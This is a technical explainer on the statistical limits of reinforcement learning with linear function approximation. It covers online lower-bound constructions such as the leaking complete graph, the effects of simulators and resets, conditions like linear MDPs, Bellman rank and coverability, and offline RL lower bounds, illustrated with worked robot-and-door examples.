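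Now consider step h. Door a* and the room's own door both lead to f, which is worth 0, so their Q* is just the immediate reward, as in the table. For any other door b,

Q*_h(a, b) = −p(a, b)/3 + p(a, b) · ( ⟨v(b), v(a*)⟩ + 1/3 ) = p(a, b) · ⟨v(b), v(a*)⟩.

The negative reward exactly cancels the 1/3 that makes the probabilities positive, leaving an expression that is linear in v(a*). The same argument applies to each earlier step, from h − 1 back to the first.

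The gap follows from the same numbers. Outside room a*, the best door is worth at least 1/6 and the next best at most 1/8, so the gap is at least 1/24. In room a*, the best door is worth 1/8 and the others at most 1/12, so the gap is again at least 1/24. In f the gap is 1.

### Guess the door or survive to the end

Before the last step, a robot that has not tried door a* sees nothing that depends on a*, because the rewards and the probabilities in the bottom row of the table are the same in all m environments. The robot can therefore learn about a* only by going through that door or by still being in a room at the last step.

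Both are unlikely. The chance of staying in the building is at most 3γ = 1/2 at each step (the proof in the paper uses a looser limit of 3/4). Over the 19 moves before the last of 20 steps, it is at most 1 in 524,288. The robot also makes fewer than two choices per episode, on average, before it drops into f, so K episodes test fewer than 2K doors. For at least one choice of a*, the probability that K episodes reveal anything is therefore at most

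2K/m + K/2^(H−1).

With d = 4,000 and H = 20, this is still below 0.2 after 50,000 episodes. Wang and colleagues prove it by comparing each environment with one that has no special door. The environments look identical until one of the two informative events happens.

A robot that has not found a* can still use the room's own door and earn 1/8. With random vectors, the best policy earns about 1/3 on average, because the inner products average close to 0. In general, Wang and colleagues show that getting within 0.05 of the best policy, even with probability just over 0.1, takes a number of samples exponential in the smaller of d and H.

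The same policy shows that the environment lacks all-policy linearity, the condition under which polynomial methods exist. If the robot always uses the room's own door after its next move, going through another door b is worth −p(a, b)/3 + p(a, b)/8 = −(5/24)·p(a, b). A linear fit would need weights whose inner product with v(b) is −5/24 for more than a million vectors in 4,000 dimensions, and no such weights exist when the vectors are random.

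The problem remains hard even when every room, including the late ones, can be reached with probability 1 by some policy. Wang and colleagues show this with a variant that adds a starting state where choosing door a* always keeps the agent in place. An agent that knows a* can wait there as long as it likes and then enter any room, but the new state does not help an agent that does not know a*.

Neither lower bound applies when the learner knows the transition probabilities. In both constructions, the learner could immediately identify a* from these probabilities, because they show which door always ends the game. In this respect, the results are weaker than those of Du and colleagues.

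*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) derives both lower bounds in another way. It defines the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much reward an agent must give up for the information it gains in a given class of environments. This coefficient is exponentially large for the class of environments with linear Q*.

### What a simulator or a saved game changes

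The leaking graph is easy to solve with a simulator, because the learner can go directly to the last step. There, the reward for going through door b in room a is p(a, b)·⟨v(b), v(a*)⟩. The learner knows p(a, b), so each query gives one exact equation for v(a*). At most d well-chosen queries (4,000 in the example) are enough to find a*, while an online agent may need hundreds of thousands of episodes.

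The robot does not need a full simulator if it can save its position and return to it. Any door other than a* and the room's own keeps it in the building with probability at least 1/6, so it needs at most six attempts on average to survive one step, and about 114 to reach the last of 20 steps. There it can try each door in turn from the same saved position. If it goes through a* on the way, it has already found the door it was looking for.

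*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves that revisiting states makes learning sample-efficient in every environment with exactly linear Q* and a gap. The agent may return only to states it visited in the current episode. It is given the size of the gap and uses it to decide when to go back. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in d, H and 1/Δ and does not depend on the number of states or actions.

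If the number of actions may be exponential, the results for exactly linear Q* are as follows.

| | Full simulator | Return to visited states | Online interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lower limit on the gap | exponential | exponential | exponential |
| Constant gap | polynomial | polynomial | exponential |

Wang and colleagues note that the second row is unusual. When an agent keeps a separate table entry for each state and action, the best known sample bounds are nearly the same with and without a simulator. They knew of only one earlier exponential separation between the two settings, and it required an agent that receives no rewards while exploring. They also give two conditions on the environment, low variance and hypercontractivity, under which online learning with a gap needs only polynomially many samples.

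The corresponding question is unresolved for function classes beyond linear ones. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives guarantees for agents that can return to visited states, when the class contains the optimal value function and one fixed distribution adequately covers the states that policies reach (a condition called coverability). The paper leaves open whether the same assumptions are insufficient for online agents without resets, which would be a new separation between the two settings.

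### Does it take exponentially many actions?

Both constructions need a number of actions exponential in d. With only ten doors per room, the robot could find the best one by trying each, because the same door is best in every room. Few real tasks have a million unrelated actions, so one could object that these environments are unrealistic.

The size of the action set cannot fully explain the hardness, because the core-set methods for one-step problems and for all-policy linearity work with any number of actions. But Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári acknowledged that their proof "critically relied" on the large action set, and Wang and colleagues listed proving a lower bound with polynomially many actions as their first open problem.

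Splitting each choice into a series of yes-or-no choices leaves only two actions per state, and twenty such choices are enough to pick one of a million doors. But the agent then passes through states in which it has made only part of a choice, and Q* must be linear in the features at those states too.

*TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) showed that an exponential lower bound holds even with few actions. With at least min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)) actions, any method needs a number of queries exponential in that minimum in the worst case, even with a full simulator and deterministic transitions.

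The environment is a guessing game in which the secret is a list of p signs, each +1 or −1. The agent enters each guess over about p steps, so it needs only about p different actions. A guess is correct if it differs from the secret in fewer than a quarter of the signs, and a correct guess ends the game with the highest reward still available. After a wrong guess, the next one must differ from it in at least a quarter of the signs, and this change multiplies the available reward by at most about 0.78. If all H/p guesses are wrong, the agent receives a reward of 1 with an exponentially small probability.

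To make Q* linear, Weisz and colleagues arranged the rewards so that the best strategy is to move towards the secret as fast as possible. The value of this strategy is a degree-four polynomial in the p signs, so it is linear in the products of up to four signs. There are about p⁴ of these products, so d ≈ p⁴ features are enough. This means p ≈ d^(1/4), which is the source of the d^(1/4) in the theorem.

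This answers the objection in principle, but the exponential growth appears only in very large problems. Ignoring constants, p = 100 means 100 actions, 10,000 steps and 100 million features. A random guess then has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right. The tree with exponentially many doors is similarly hard with 3,000 features and 20 steps.

### When the number of actions is fixed

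Weisz, Szepesvári and György's method TensorPlan gets within δ of the best value with a number of queries polynomial in (dH/δ)^A, where A is the number of actions. It only has to return to states it has already visited. For linear Q*, the proof requires deterministic transitions but allows random rewards. Exactly linear Q* is therefore enough in such environments if A does not grow with d and H, for example when there are two or three actions.

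The first version of the method applies when the optimal value of each state is linear in the state's features, and it also allows random transitions. In every state, at least one action is optimal. With the correct weights, the value of the state equals that action's expected reward plus the expected value of the next state, so the action's discrepancy is zero, and so is the product of the discrepancies of all A actions. This product is linear in a much longer list of unknowns, made up of roughly d^A products of weights. The method rules out wrong candidates by finding states where the product of discrepancies is not zero.

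Because A is in the exponent, the guarantee is useful only when there are very few actions. For two actions, 100 features, 50 steps and δ = 0.1, the term (dH/δ)^A is 2.5 billion, far below the 2^50 ≈ 10^15 possible action sequences. For ten actions and ten steps, with the same d and δ, it is 10^40, far more than the 10^10 possible sequences. Errors in the features also do more harm as A grows. If the features are off by η, the method's loss is proportional to η^(1/A), apart from factors polynomial in d and H. With four actions, an error of 0.0001 becomes 0.1 before those factors.

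Two cases remained unsettled in 2021. The first is linear Q* with a fixed number of actions and random transitions. Weisz, Szepesvári and György had neither a polynomial method nor an exponential lower bound for it. The second is an online agent with a constant gap and only polynomially many actions. They expected that Wang and colleagues' idea of making late steps unlikely would extend their own lower bound to this case, but they did not prove it.

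More recent surveys of the literature report no general solution. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, list no sample bounds for linear Q* published after 2021. Ke, Zhang and Wang (March 2026), in *Frozen Policy Iteration*, list algorithms that require a fully deterministic environment, a gap with deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state, or a gap and the ability to return to visited states. None of these covers two actions with random transitions and no gap, so even for two actions it appears to be unknown whether an exactly linear Q* is enough.

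## Conditions on features and dynamics that make learning efficient

Linear Q* alone is not enough for efficient learning, so the features must describe more than Q*, the environment must be simpler, or the agent must have better access to it.

### Features that fit every policy

Under all-policy linearity, the agent can start fitting a linear function from the first episode, because the total rewards it collects under any policy are noisy samples of such a function. The leaking complete graph lacks this property, since no linear function matches the values of the policy that always uses the room's own door.

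With a simulator, the core-set method of Lattimore and colleagues evaluates each policy by playing it to the end, so errors in the fit for one step do not carry back to the fit for the step before, as they do in least-squares value iteration. If the features have an error of at most δ, the method's loss is of order √d·H²·δ. Exact features meet this condition for every δ, so we can choose δ to suit the accuracy we want. To get within ε of the best policy, δ must be about ε/(√d·H²), and the bound of d·H⁴/δ² samples becomes d²H⁸/ε² queries.

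Whether an online agent could do the same was an open problem until Weisz, György and Szepesvári (2023) solved it in *Online RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs*. They started from the fact that features can be linear for every policy's Q-function without predicting rewards or transitions. Suppose a lobby has two doors. The left door gives no reward and leads to a corridor where either door gives a reward of 1. The right door gives an immediate reward of 1 and leads to an empty room where either door gives 0. A single feature, equal to 1 in the lobby and the corridor and 0 in the empty room, gives the Q-function of every policy. But both lobby doors have the same feature value, so the feature cannot predict which door gives the immediate reward or where each door leads.

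Weisz and colleagues proved that such exceptions occur only because of states where the choice of action barely matters. If the choice matters by at least some α in every state, the rewards and transitions are linear in the features. An agent can therefore take any action in the unimportant states and add up the rewards until it reaches a state where the choice matters. In the example, skipping the corridor and the empty room leaves a lobby with two doors that each give a reward of 1.

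The agent does not know in advance which states are unimportant. The SkippyEleanor algorithm guesses which ones are, learns as if the guess were right, and checks the new data against its predictions. Each failed check shrinks an ellipsoid that contains the possible weights, and this can happen only about d times per step. The algorithm needs on the order of d⁷H¹¹/ε² interactions, up to logarithmic factors, which is polynomial but huge. With 100 features and two actions, d⁷H¹¹ is smaller than 2^H only for horizons of more than about 120 steps.

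SkippyEleanor also has no known efficient implementation. Frozen Policy Iteration, an online algorithm by Ke and colleagues, runs in polynomial time if transitions are deterministic, even if rewards and starting states are random. With random starting states, an agent may never see the same state twice, so it cannot return to remeasure old actions after its policy changes. The algorithm therefore keeps only data that will stay valid. It treats an action as covered if the existing data predict its value accurately enough. After each episode, it finds the last uncovered action and stores it with the total reward from there on. Every later action was covered, and the algorithm no longer changes its policy in states where all actions are covered. Because transitions are deterministic, the same action always leads through the same states, where the policy is now fixed, so the stored total remains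 a valid sample.

This algorithm's regret, the total reward it loses over T episodes compared with the best policy, is of order √(d²H⁶T), so its average loss per episode falls below ε after about d²H⁶/ε² episodes. For 100 features and 50 steps, this is 1.6 × 10^14/ε² episodes, compared with 4.9 × 10^32/ε² interactions for SkippyEleanor. Ke and colleagues note that in many standard control benchmarks, randomness comes mainly from the starting state.

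### Features that predict what happens next

In a linear MDP, the expected reward of an action is linear in φ(s, a), and so is the expected value of every function of the next state, including the next state's value under a given policy π. Q^π is the sum of the expected reward and this expected value, so it is linear too. Linear MDPs therefore have all-policy linearity, but the lobby example shows that the converse is false.

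Requiring this for every function is a strong condition. For a robot with a camera, the features would have to predict the average of any property of the next picture, whether or not it matters for the reward. The leaking graph fails the condition for a simple property, whether the robot is still in the building. Going through door b in room a keeps the robot in the building with probability p(a, b), and the features are p(a, b)·v(b). To predict that probability, the weights would need an inner product of exactly 1 with every v(b). There are more than a million of these vectors in 4,000 dimensions, so this is impossible if they are random.

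The standard algorithm for linear MDPs, LSVI-UCB, comes from *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. Before each episode, it works backward from the last step and fits the weights by regression to

reward + max over a′ of the predicted value at the next state.

It then adds a bonus of β·√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) to each prediction, where Λ summarizes the feature vectors seen so far and β is a constant. The bonus is large for feature directions with little data, which encourages the agent to try actions it knows little about. Steier gives a sample complexity of d³H⁴/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, later reduced the regret to the best possible order, again up to logarithmic factors, with an algorithm that is still computationally efficient. These results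 assume that the learner knows φ. If it does not, the environment is a low-rank MDP and the learner must also find the features.

Bellman completeness is a weaker condition than a linear MDP. It requires that, for any weights at step h + 1, the expected value of the regression target above, computed without a bonus, is linear in the features at step h. This condition does not cover LSVI-UCB, whose predictions include a bonus that is not linear in the features. The bonus causes no problem in a linear MDP, because the expected value of every function of the next state is linear in the features.

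With linear Q* alone, the target is certain to be linear only if the weights at the next step are already right. A small error in those weights can produce a target that no weights fit, and the next regression may amplify the error. Under completeness, each regression adds only its own sampling error, so the errors add up instead of multiplying. The leaking graph violates completeness even when the next step's weights are zero. The target is then the immediate reward, which is −p(a, b)/3 for most doors, and fitting it would take weights whose inner product with every one of those million vectors is −1/3.

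Learning under linear Bellman completeness takes polynomially many samples, although the algorithms that achieve this in general require intractable computation. Ke and colleagues also point out that adding features can destroy completeness, because every new feature adds predictions at step h + 1 whose targets must be linear at step h. Adding features can't destroy all-policy linearity, since the extra features can have a weight of zero. This difference matters for large neural networks, where nobody can pick out just the right features by hand.

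### How often can the agent be surprised?

The maximum in the regression target makes it a nonlinear function of the weights. The learner can avoid the maximum if the optimal value of each state, V*(s), is also linear, in known state features ψ(s). It then guesses two sets of weights, θ for Q* and w for V*, and checks whether

average of [ ⟨θ, φ(s, a)⟩ − reward − ⟨w, ψ(s′)⟩ ]

is zero on its data. For the true weights, the average is zero (apart from sampling noise) however the agent chose its actions. For any other guess, it is the inner product of the error in the weights with the average features. The data can therefore contradict a guess in only as many independent ways as φ and ψ have dimensions together. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *Bilinear Classes*, proved that polynomially many samples are enough under this condition.

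The leaking graph nearly satisfies this condition. The optimal value of room b is ⟨v(b), v(a*)⟩ + 1/3, which is linear in (1, v(b)), for every room except a*, where the formula gives 4/3 but the true value is 1/8. Because a* is a different room in each environment, the table of room values across all environments is obtained by subtracting 29/24 times the identity matrix from a matrix of rank at most d + 1. State features that work in every environment would therefore need more than a million dimensions.

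Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, had used the same kind of counting for any class of candidate Q-functions, linear or not. They test a candidate f at step h by letting some policy choose the first h − 1 actions, then taking the action f ranks highest at each of steps h and h + 1. The candidate's average Bellman error is the average of f(s_h, a_h) − reward − f(s_{h+1}, a_{h+1}). It is zero for Q*, whichever policy chose the first actions.

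At step 2 of the robot example, the robot is either in the hall or in the yard. Suppose candidate A is too high by 0.4 in the hall, B is too high by 0.6 in the yard, and C is too high by 0.2 in the hall and too low by 0.2 in the yard. Each candidate's average error then depends on how the robot chose its first door.

| First door | Q* | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left (hall) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
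| Always right (yard) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Left half the time | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Left 3 times in 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

Each row is a weighted average of the first two, so the matrix has rank 2. Adding more policies and candidates would not change this. A candidate that passes the tests in the first two rows passes all the others. One test is not enough, because a candidate like C can pass it despite having errors, as C does when the robot flips a coin and the errors cancel.

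The Bellman rank M is the largest rank of this matrix at any step. The algorithm of Jiang and colleagues, OLIVE, uses it as follows:

1. Among the candidates that have passed every test so far, pick the one that predicts the highest total reward. Q* is always among them, so this prediction is at least as high as the best achievable reward.
2. Play the candidate's policy. If it earns what the candidate predicted, it is optimal and the search ends.
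3. Otherwise, the candidate has a nonzero average error at some step under its own policy, because the predicted total minus the actual total is the sum of these errors. Remove every candidate that has a nonzero error at that step under that policy, and start again.

In step 3, the candidate has a zero in every earlier row for that time step and a nonzero entry in the new row, so the new row is not a linear combination of the earlier ones. A matrix of rank M has at most M linearly independent rows, so this can happen at most M times per time step, or MH times in total. With sampling noise, the full bound for N candidates and K actions is of order M²H³K·log(N)/ε² episodes, up to further logarithmic factors.

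In the binary tree with one rewarded leaf, a deterministic policy reaches only one room on each level, and each false candidate predicts a reward behind a different room or its neighbouring door. With 20 levels, the matrix for the last choice of door is close to an identity matrix with 262,144 rows, so each failed prediction rules out only one or two leaves. The Bellman rank is much smaller in many other environments. It is at most the number of states if the learner keeps a table, and at most the rank of the transition matrix in a low-rank MDP. If the learner sees images generated by a small number of hidden states, the Bellman rank is at most the number of hidden states, however many images there are.

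### Environments where chance does less harm

Other conditions restrict the environment, and their only assumption about the features is that Q* is linear in them. The strictest is that the environment is fully deterministic. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* (Wen and Van Roy, 2013) gives an algorithm for this case that works even if the starting state changes every episode. Each transition the algorithm observes limits the possible values of one action. In every state, it takes the action whose value could be highest within these limits.

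The algorithm acts suboptimally in at most as many episodes as the eluder dimension of the class, which is roughly the length of the longest list of state-action pairs in which the values of earlier pairs never determine the value of the next. For d linear features per step, this dimension is dH. Wen and Van Roy also tested the algorithm on balancing an inverted pendulum with small random disturbances, which the theorem does not cover, and it still did better than least-squares value iteration by orders of magnitude. The theorem does not apply to the two lower bounds for linear Q* because the tree with exponentially many doors has random last-step rewards and the leaking graph has random transitions.

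Wang and colleagues allow random transitions but require a suboptimality gap and limit how unevenly a policy's losses may be spread. Their learner fits its weights to the total rewards of its current policy, which are too low wherever that policy still makes mistakes later. Under the low-variance condition, every policy π satisfies

average of (V* − V^π)² ≤ C · (average of V* − V^π)²

over the states it reaches at each step. If a policy loses 0.25 in one state out of a thousand and nothing elsewhere, C has to be at least 1,000. A small C therefore rules out policies whose mistakes are confined to rare states, where the agent would hardly ever see them.

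The hypercontractivity condition applies the same idea to the features. It requires that, for every policy and every direction v, the average of ⟨φ, v⟩⁴ is at most C times the square of the average of ⟨φ, v⟩². For normally distributed features, C = 3 is enough. In the leaking graph, the robot is still in a room at the last of 20 steps in at most one in 524,288 episodes. In the other episodes, both the loss and the features can be zero at that step, and then both conditions hold only if C is at least 524,288.

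If either condition holds and there is a gap, the learner needs a number of episodes that is polynomial in 1/ε and does not depend on the number of actions, provided that ε is small enough compared with the gap, 1/C, 1/d and 1/H. The conditions are hard to check because they must hold for every policy. Wang and colleagues ask whether more natural conditions could replace them.

### Returning to visited states

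Better access to the environment can replace Bellman completeness even when the candidates for Q* are neural networks. Suppose an action leads to a room worth 0 or a room worth 1 with equal probability. A prediction of 0.5 is correct, but its squared difference from either outcome is 0.25. An online agent that measures squared errors can't distinguish this noise from a wrong prediction. Existing online methods remove the noise by fitting the target with a second function from the same class of candidates, which works only if the class is Bellman complete.

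*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* removes it by going back. The agent returns to the state, repeats the action K times and averages the outcomes, which reduces the noise to 0.25/K. The same K outcomes serve to test every candidate. The algorithm, SimGolf, keeps the candidates with small squared errors and follows the one that predicts the highest reward. It needs the class to contain Q* and the environment to have low coverability, defined as

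C = min over distributions μ of the max over policies π and pairs (s, a) of d^π(s, a)/μ(s, a),

where d^π(s, a) is the probability that π reaches s and takes a at a given step. The number of samples is of order H⁵C²·log(N)/ε⁴ for N candidates. The agent needs to return to states only during training and can use the finished policy without doing so.

In the binary tree, a policy can reach any chosen leaf with certainty. The distribution μ must therefore give every leaf a probability of at least 1/C, so C is at least the number of leaves. In the leaking graph, C is about a million or more, because a policy can pick any of a million actions in the same state.

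Returning to saved states also seems to help in practice. Go-Explore, which does this, clearly outperformed the best online agents on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires systematic exploration. However, this is only one game, and Go-Explore is a different algorithm from SimGolf, which has no known efficient implementation.

### How hard are the usual benchmarks?

All these conditions exclude the worst cases, but the worst cases may be unlike the environments people actually use. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) tested this on BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen benchmark and 33 MiniGrid gridworlds. The horizons range from 10 to 200 steps, and Laidlaw and colleagues shortened some of them to keep the number of states manageable.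 They used a program to list every state and transition, up to tens of millions of states per environment, so they could calculate Q* and various sample bounds exactly.

They found that an agent can often act optimally using only the values of purely random behaviour. This is also true in the first robot example, where the door with the highest value under the coin-flip policy is the best one in every room. The table compares this with the results of PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm, after up to five million steps.

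| Best action under random play is always optimal | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO therefore succeeded in 77% of the environments with this property and in 29% of the others.

The effective horizon quantifies this observation. It is defined using an agent that tries every sequence of k actions from its current position, completes m episodes with random actions after each sequence, and commits to the first action of the best sequence. With A available actions, repeating this at each of H steps takes H²·A^k·m steps of interaction. The effective horizon E is the smallest value of k + log_A(m) with which the agent finds an optimal policy at least half the time, so the agent needs H²·A^E steps of interaction to do so.

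If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, as in the binary tree, E is about H, so the bound is no real improvement on the worst case. If every correct action adds 1 to the total reward, E is close to a constant, even if the agent receives the whole reward only at the end. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, E is at most 10.2. This gives a bound of about 180 million steps, compared with a worst-case bound of about 10^25. PPO and DQN (deep Q-network) each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

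Across the BRIDGE environments that each algorithm solved, the rank correlation between this bound and the number of steps the algorithm needed was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, compared with 0.24 and 0.15 for the worst-case bound. The effective horizon also correctly predicted whether an algorithm would succeed in 86% of cases for both PPO and DQN. Always predicting success would have been right in 61% of cases for PPO and 75% for DQN, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on the same data, so the improvement for DQN is modest. Predictions of how extra rewards for progress would change the learning time were weaker, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

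These results support the objection in part. Many benchmarks are far from the worst case because random play already picks up their rewards. But the effective horizon does not involve features. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, an agent can memorize a sequence of actions, and Laidlaw and colleagues say their analysis does not cover random environments or generalization between similar states. We therefore cannot use it to predict whether a given encoder will help an agent that sees new images in every episode.

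The following table lists sample complexities without constants or logarithmic factors. The powers of H are not strictly comparable, because the bound for Bellman rank assumes a total reward of at most 1, while most of the others allow a reward of up to 1 per step.

| Condition | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All-policy linearity | simulator | d²H⁸/ε² queries |
| All-policy linearity | online | d⁷H¹¹/ε² steps |
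| All-policy linearity, deterministic transitions | online | d²H⁶/ε² episodes |
| Linear MDP, known features | online | d³H⁴/ε² episodes |
| Linear Bellman completeness | online | polynomial |
| Linear Q* and linear V* | online | polynomial |
| Bellman rank M, N candidates, K actions | online | M²H³K·log(N)/ε² episodes |
| Linear Q*, nothing random | online | dH episodes |
| Linear Q*, gap, and low variance or hypercontractivity | online | polynomial |
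| Linear Q*, gap | return to visited states | polynomial |
| Q* among N candidates, coverability C | return to visited states | H⁵C²·log(N)/ε⁴ samples |
| Effective horizon E, A actions, nothing random | online | H²·A^E steps |

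## Good features and a fixed dataset

Krishnamurthy and colleagues name exploration and error amplification as two main challenges in reinforcement learning. In error amplification, small mistakes about later steps grow into large mistakes about earlier ones. Offline (or batch) reinforcement learning removes exploration, because the learner receives a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or driving logs, and cannot collect more. The learner must either estimate the value of a given policy (policy evaluation) or find a good policy. Each data point is usually a single transition, consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state.

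### A hundred rooms and eight features

In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) assume all-policy linearity and data that cover the feature space as well as possible. When feature vectors have length at most 1, this means that the average of ⟨φ, v⟩² over the data is 1/d for every unit vector v. In a one-step problem, polynomially many such records give a good fit in every state. But over H steps, evaluating any policy to within a constant error takes on the order of (d/2)^H records in the worst case.

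For d = 8 and H = 20, their environment is a 20-level building with four ordinary rooms and one atrium on each level. The robot starts in the top atrium. In the table, e_i is the vector with a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere.

| Room and door | Next room | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary room c, left | atrium one level down | e_c |
| Ordinary room c, right | room c one level down | e_{c+4} |
| Atrium, either door | atrium one level down | (e_1 + e_2 + e_3 + e_4)/2 |

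Ordinary rooms give no reward until the last level, where the reward is +1 or −1 at random. In one version of the building, these rewards average exactly 0 and the atria give nothing. In the other, they average 2^−20, about one millionth, and the atria give 0.5 on the top level, 0.25 on the next and so on, for a total of 1. Whatever the robot does, it earns an average of 0 in the first version and 1 in the second.

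The dataset contains both doors of every ordinary room equally often, so it covers all eight feature directions evenly, but it contains no atria. In the data, the two versions therefore differ only in their last-level rewards, and distinguishing an average of 0 from an average of one millionth takes on the order of 4^20 ≈ 10^12 records. A robot in the building could tell the versions apart after its first move by whether it received 0.5.

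Finding a good policy is just as hard. If the robot can first choose between a fixed reward of 0.5 and entering the building, the learner has to determine which version it is in to choose correctly.

### How a small error becomes a large one

The natural algorithm, like least-squares value iteration, works backward from the last level. Suppose the true values are all 0, but the fit for some level predicts x for the atrium. On the level above, the left door of every ordinary room leads to that atrium, so the regression sets all four of their weights to x. The features of the atrium on this level are half the sum of those four rooms' features, so its predicted value is 2x. The error doubles with every level and is about a million times larger after 20 levels.

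Bellman completeness would prevent this, but the building does not satisfy it. The correct target for the upper atrium is x, and no linear function can give x for both the four left doors and the atrium.

Without completeness, the error's growth depends on how much the data differ from what the policy would encounter next. Wang, Foster and Kakade measure this distribution shift with a number C for each step. For every direction v, the average of ⟨φ, v⟩² over the next states and the policy's actions there must be at most C times its average over the data for that step. The squared error can then grow by a factor of C per step, and the error by √C. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so the learner needs C^20 times as much data to offset 20 steps of growth.

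| Shift C | Error growth per step | Error growth over 20 steps | Extra data to offset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 2.6 | 6.7 times |
| 2.25 | 1.5 | about 3,300 | 11 million times |
| 4 | 2 | about 1 million | 10^12 times |

Data can cover every feature direction and still differ greatly from the data the policy would generate, so good coverage does not guarantee a small C. In general, C is close to 1 only if the data come from a policy similar to the one being evaluated, in which case there is less to gain from offline learning.

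### Would a better dataset help?

The dataset above leaves out the only rooms the robot visits. There are only 100 rooms, and a dataset that included all of them would solve the problem.

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) answers this objection by allowing the best possible dataset. Someone who knows all the candidate environments, but not which one is real, chooses the entries in advance. Each entry gives the exact reward and transition probabilities, so there is no sampling error to amplify. With a fixed horizon H, dH entries would be enough. Zanette's environment has no fixed horizon and discounts a reward t steps ahead by a factor of γ^t.

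In the starting state, one action gives a reward of 1/2 and ends the episode. Every other action is a vector a with length at most 1 and no negative coordinates, and it continues the episode with probability ⟨a, w⟩/γ (capped at 1), where w is an unknown vector of length 1. The environment has two versions, and Q* is linear in both. In the first, the vector actions never give a reward. In the second, those that point almost exactly along w give a small reward, and choosing w forever has value 1.

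A batch learner can calculate w from the transition probabilities in even a modest dataset. But the two versions differ only in the rewards near w, so the dataset has to cover every place where w might be. For 22 features and γ = 0.99, "near" means within about 8 degrees, and Zanette's bound requires more than 200 billion entries. An online agent needs only 22 trials, because it can try 21 actions, calculate w from the exact transition probabilities and then try w. The batch learner cannot take that last step because its dataset is fixed.

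### Even coverage of states

No dataset can cover the infinitely many actions in Zanette's construction evenly, so that result left open a 2019 conjecture by Chen and Jiang about a stronger form of coverage, called concentrability. Concentrability uses the same ratio as coverability, but μ is now the distribution of the dataset. If the ratio is at most C, no policy reaches any state-action pair more than C times as often as it appears in the data.

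Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, proved that this is not enough either. Their construction has only three steps, two actions, a constant suboptimality gap and C = 16, and every policy's value function is linear in two features. The number of records needed still grows at least in proportion to S^(1/3), where S is the number of states.

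In the robot example, the left door of the lobby leads to a reward of 3/8. The right door leads to a random room from a subset of a huge set of middle rooms. Both doors of a middle room have the same effect. From a room in the subset, the robot reaches either a prize room worth 1 or an empty room. From any other middle room, it would reach either a room Z or the empty room. The learner doesn't know which rooms are in the subset or which of two versions of the building is the real one.

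| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle rooms in the subset | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of the prize from a room in the subset | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from any other middle room | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of every middle room | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of middle-room records leading to the prize | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of middle-room records leading to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |

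The robot should go left in version 1 and right in version 2. The dataset covers all middle rooms evenly but not the reward in Z, which no policy can reach. Both versions produce the same proportions of outcomes, so the learner can hardly tell them apart until it has several records from the same room. With enough rooms, the dataset almost never contains such repeats. An online robot would only need to go right a few dozen times and average its rewards.

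The constants are small, so even for a trillion states the proof rules out success only with about 500 records or fewer. The bound matters because it grows without limit as S grows, although the number of features stays at two.

This dataset includes rooms that the robot can never enter, which Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. They also prove a version in which policies generate all the data. It uses several layers of middle rooms, so that reaching Z is extremely unlikely instead of impossible. The number of samples needed is then either polynomial in S or exponential in C or the effective horizon. Both constructions need random transitions. If transitions are deterministic, a class that contains Q* and a dataset with concentrability are enough for sample-efficient learning.

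### Keeping whole episodes

In the building with the huge number of middle rooms, the dataset consists of separate transitions. If it consisted of complete episodes from the lobby, the learner could average the total reward of those that began with the right door, as the online robot does. Foster and colleagues left open whether whole episodes help in general.

*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári, 2024) showed that data from complete episodes is enough for sample-efficient learning under all-policy linearity and concentrability. Like SkippyEleanor, the method skips unimportant states and adds up the rewards along the way. It needs complete episodes because a single transition ends too early to give this sum. The learner considers many guesses about which states to skip, keeps those that give reliable estimates, and follows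 the one that predicts the highest value at the start.

This takes on the order of C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, reduced this to C³H⁷d³/ε². They also showed how to evaluate a policy with C⁵H⁷d³/ε² episodes if the learner knows the policy that collected the data. For 100 features, 20 steps and C = 10, the improved bound for finding a policy is still about 10^18/ε², and they know of no computationally efficient way to run the algorithm. In practice, anyone who collects data should store whole episodes, because splitting them into transitions can destroy information that the learner needs.

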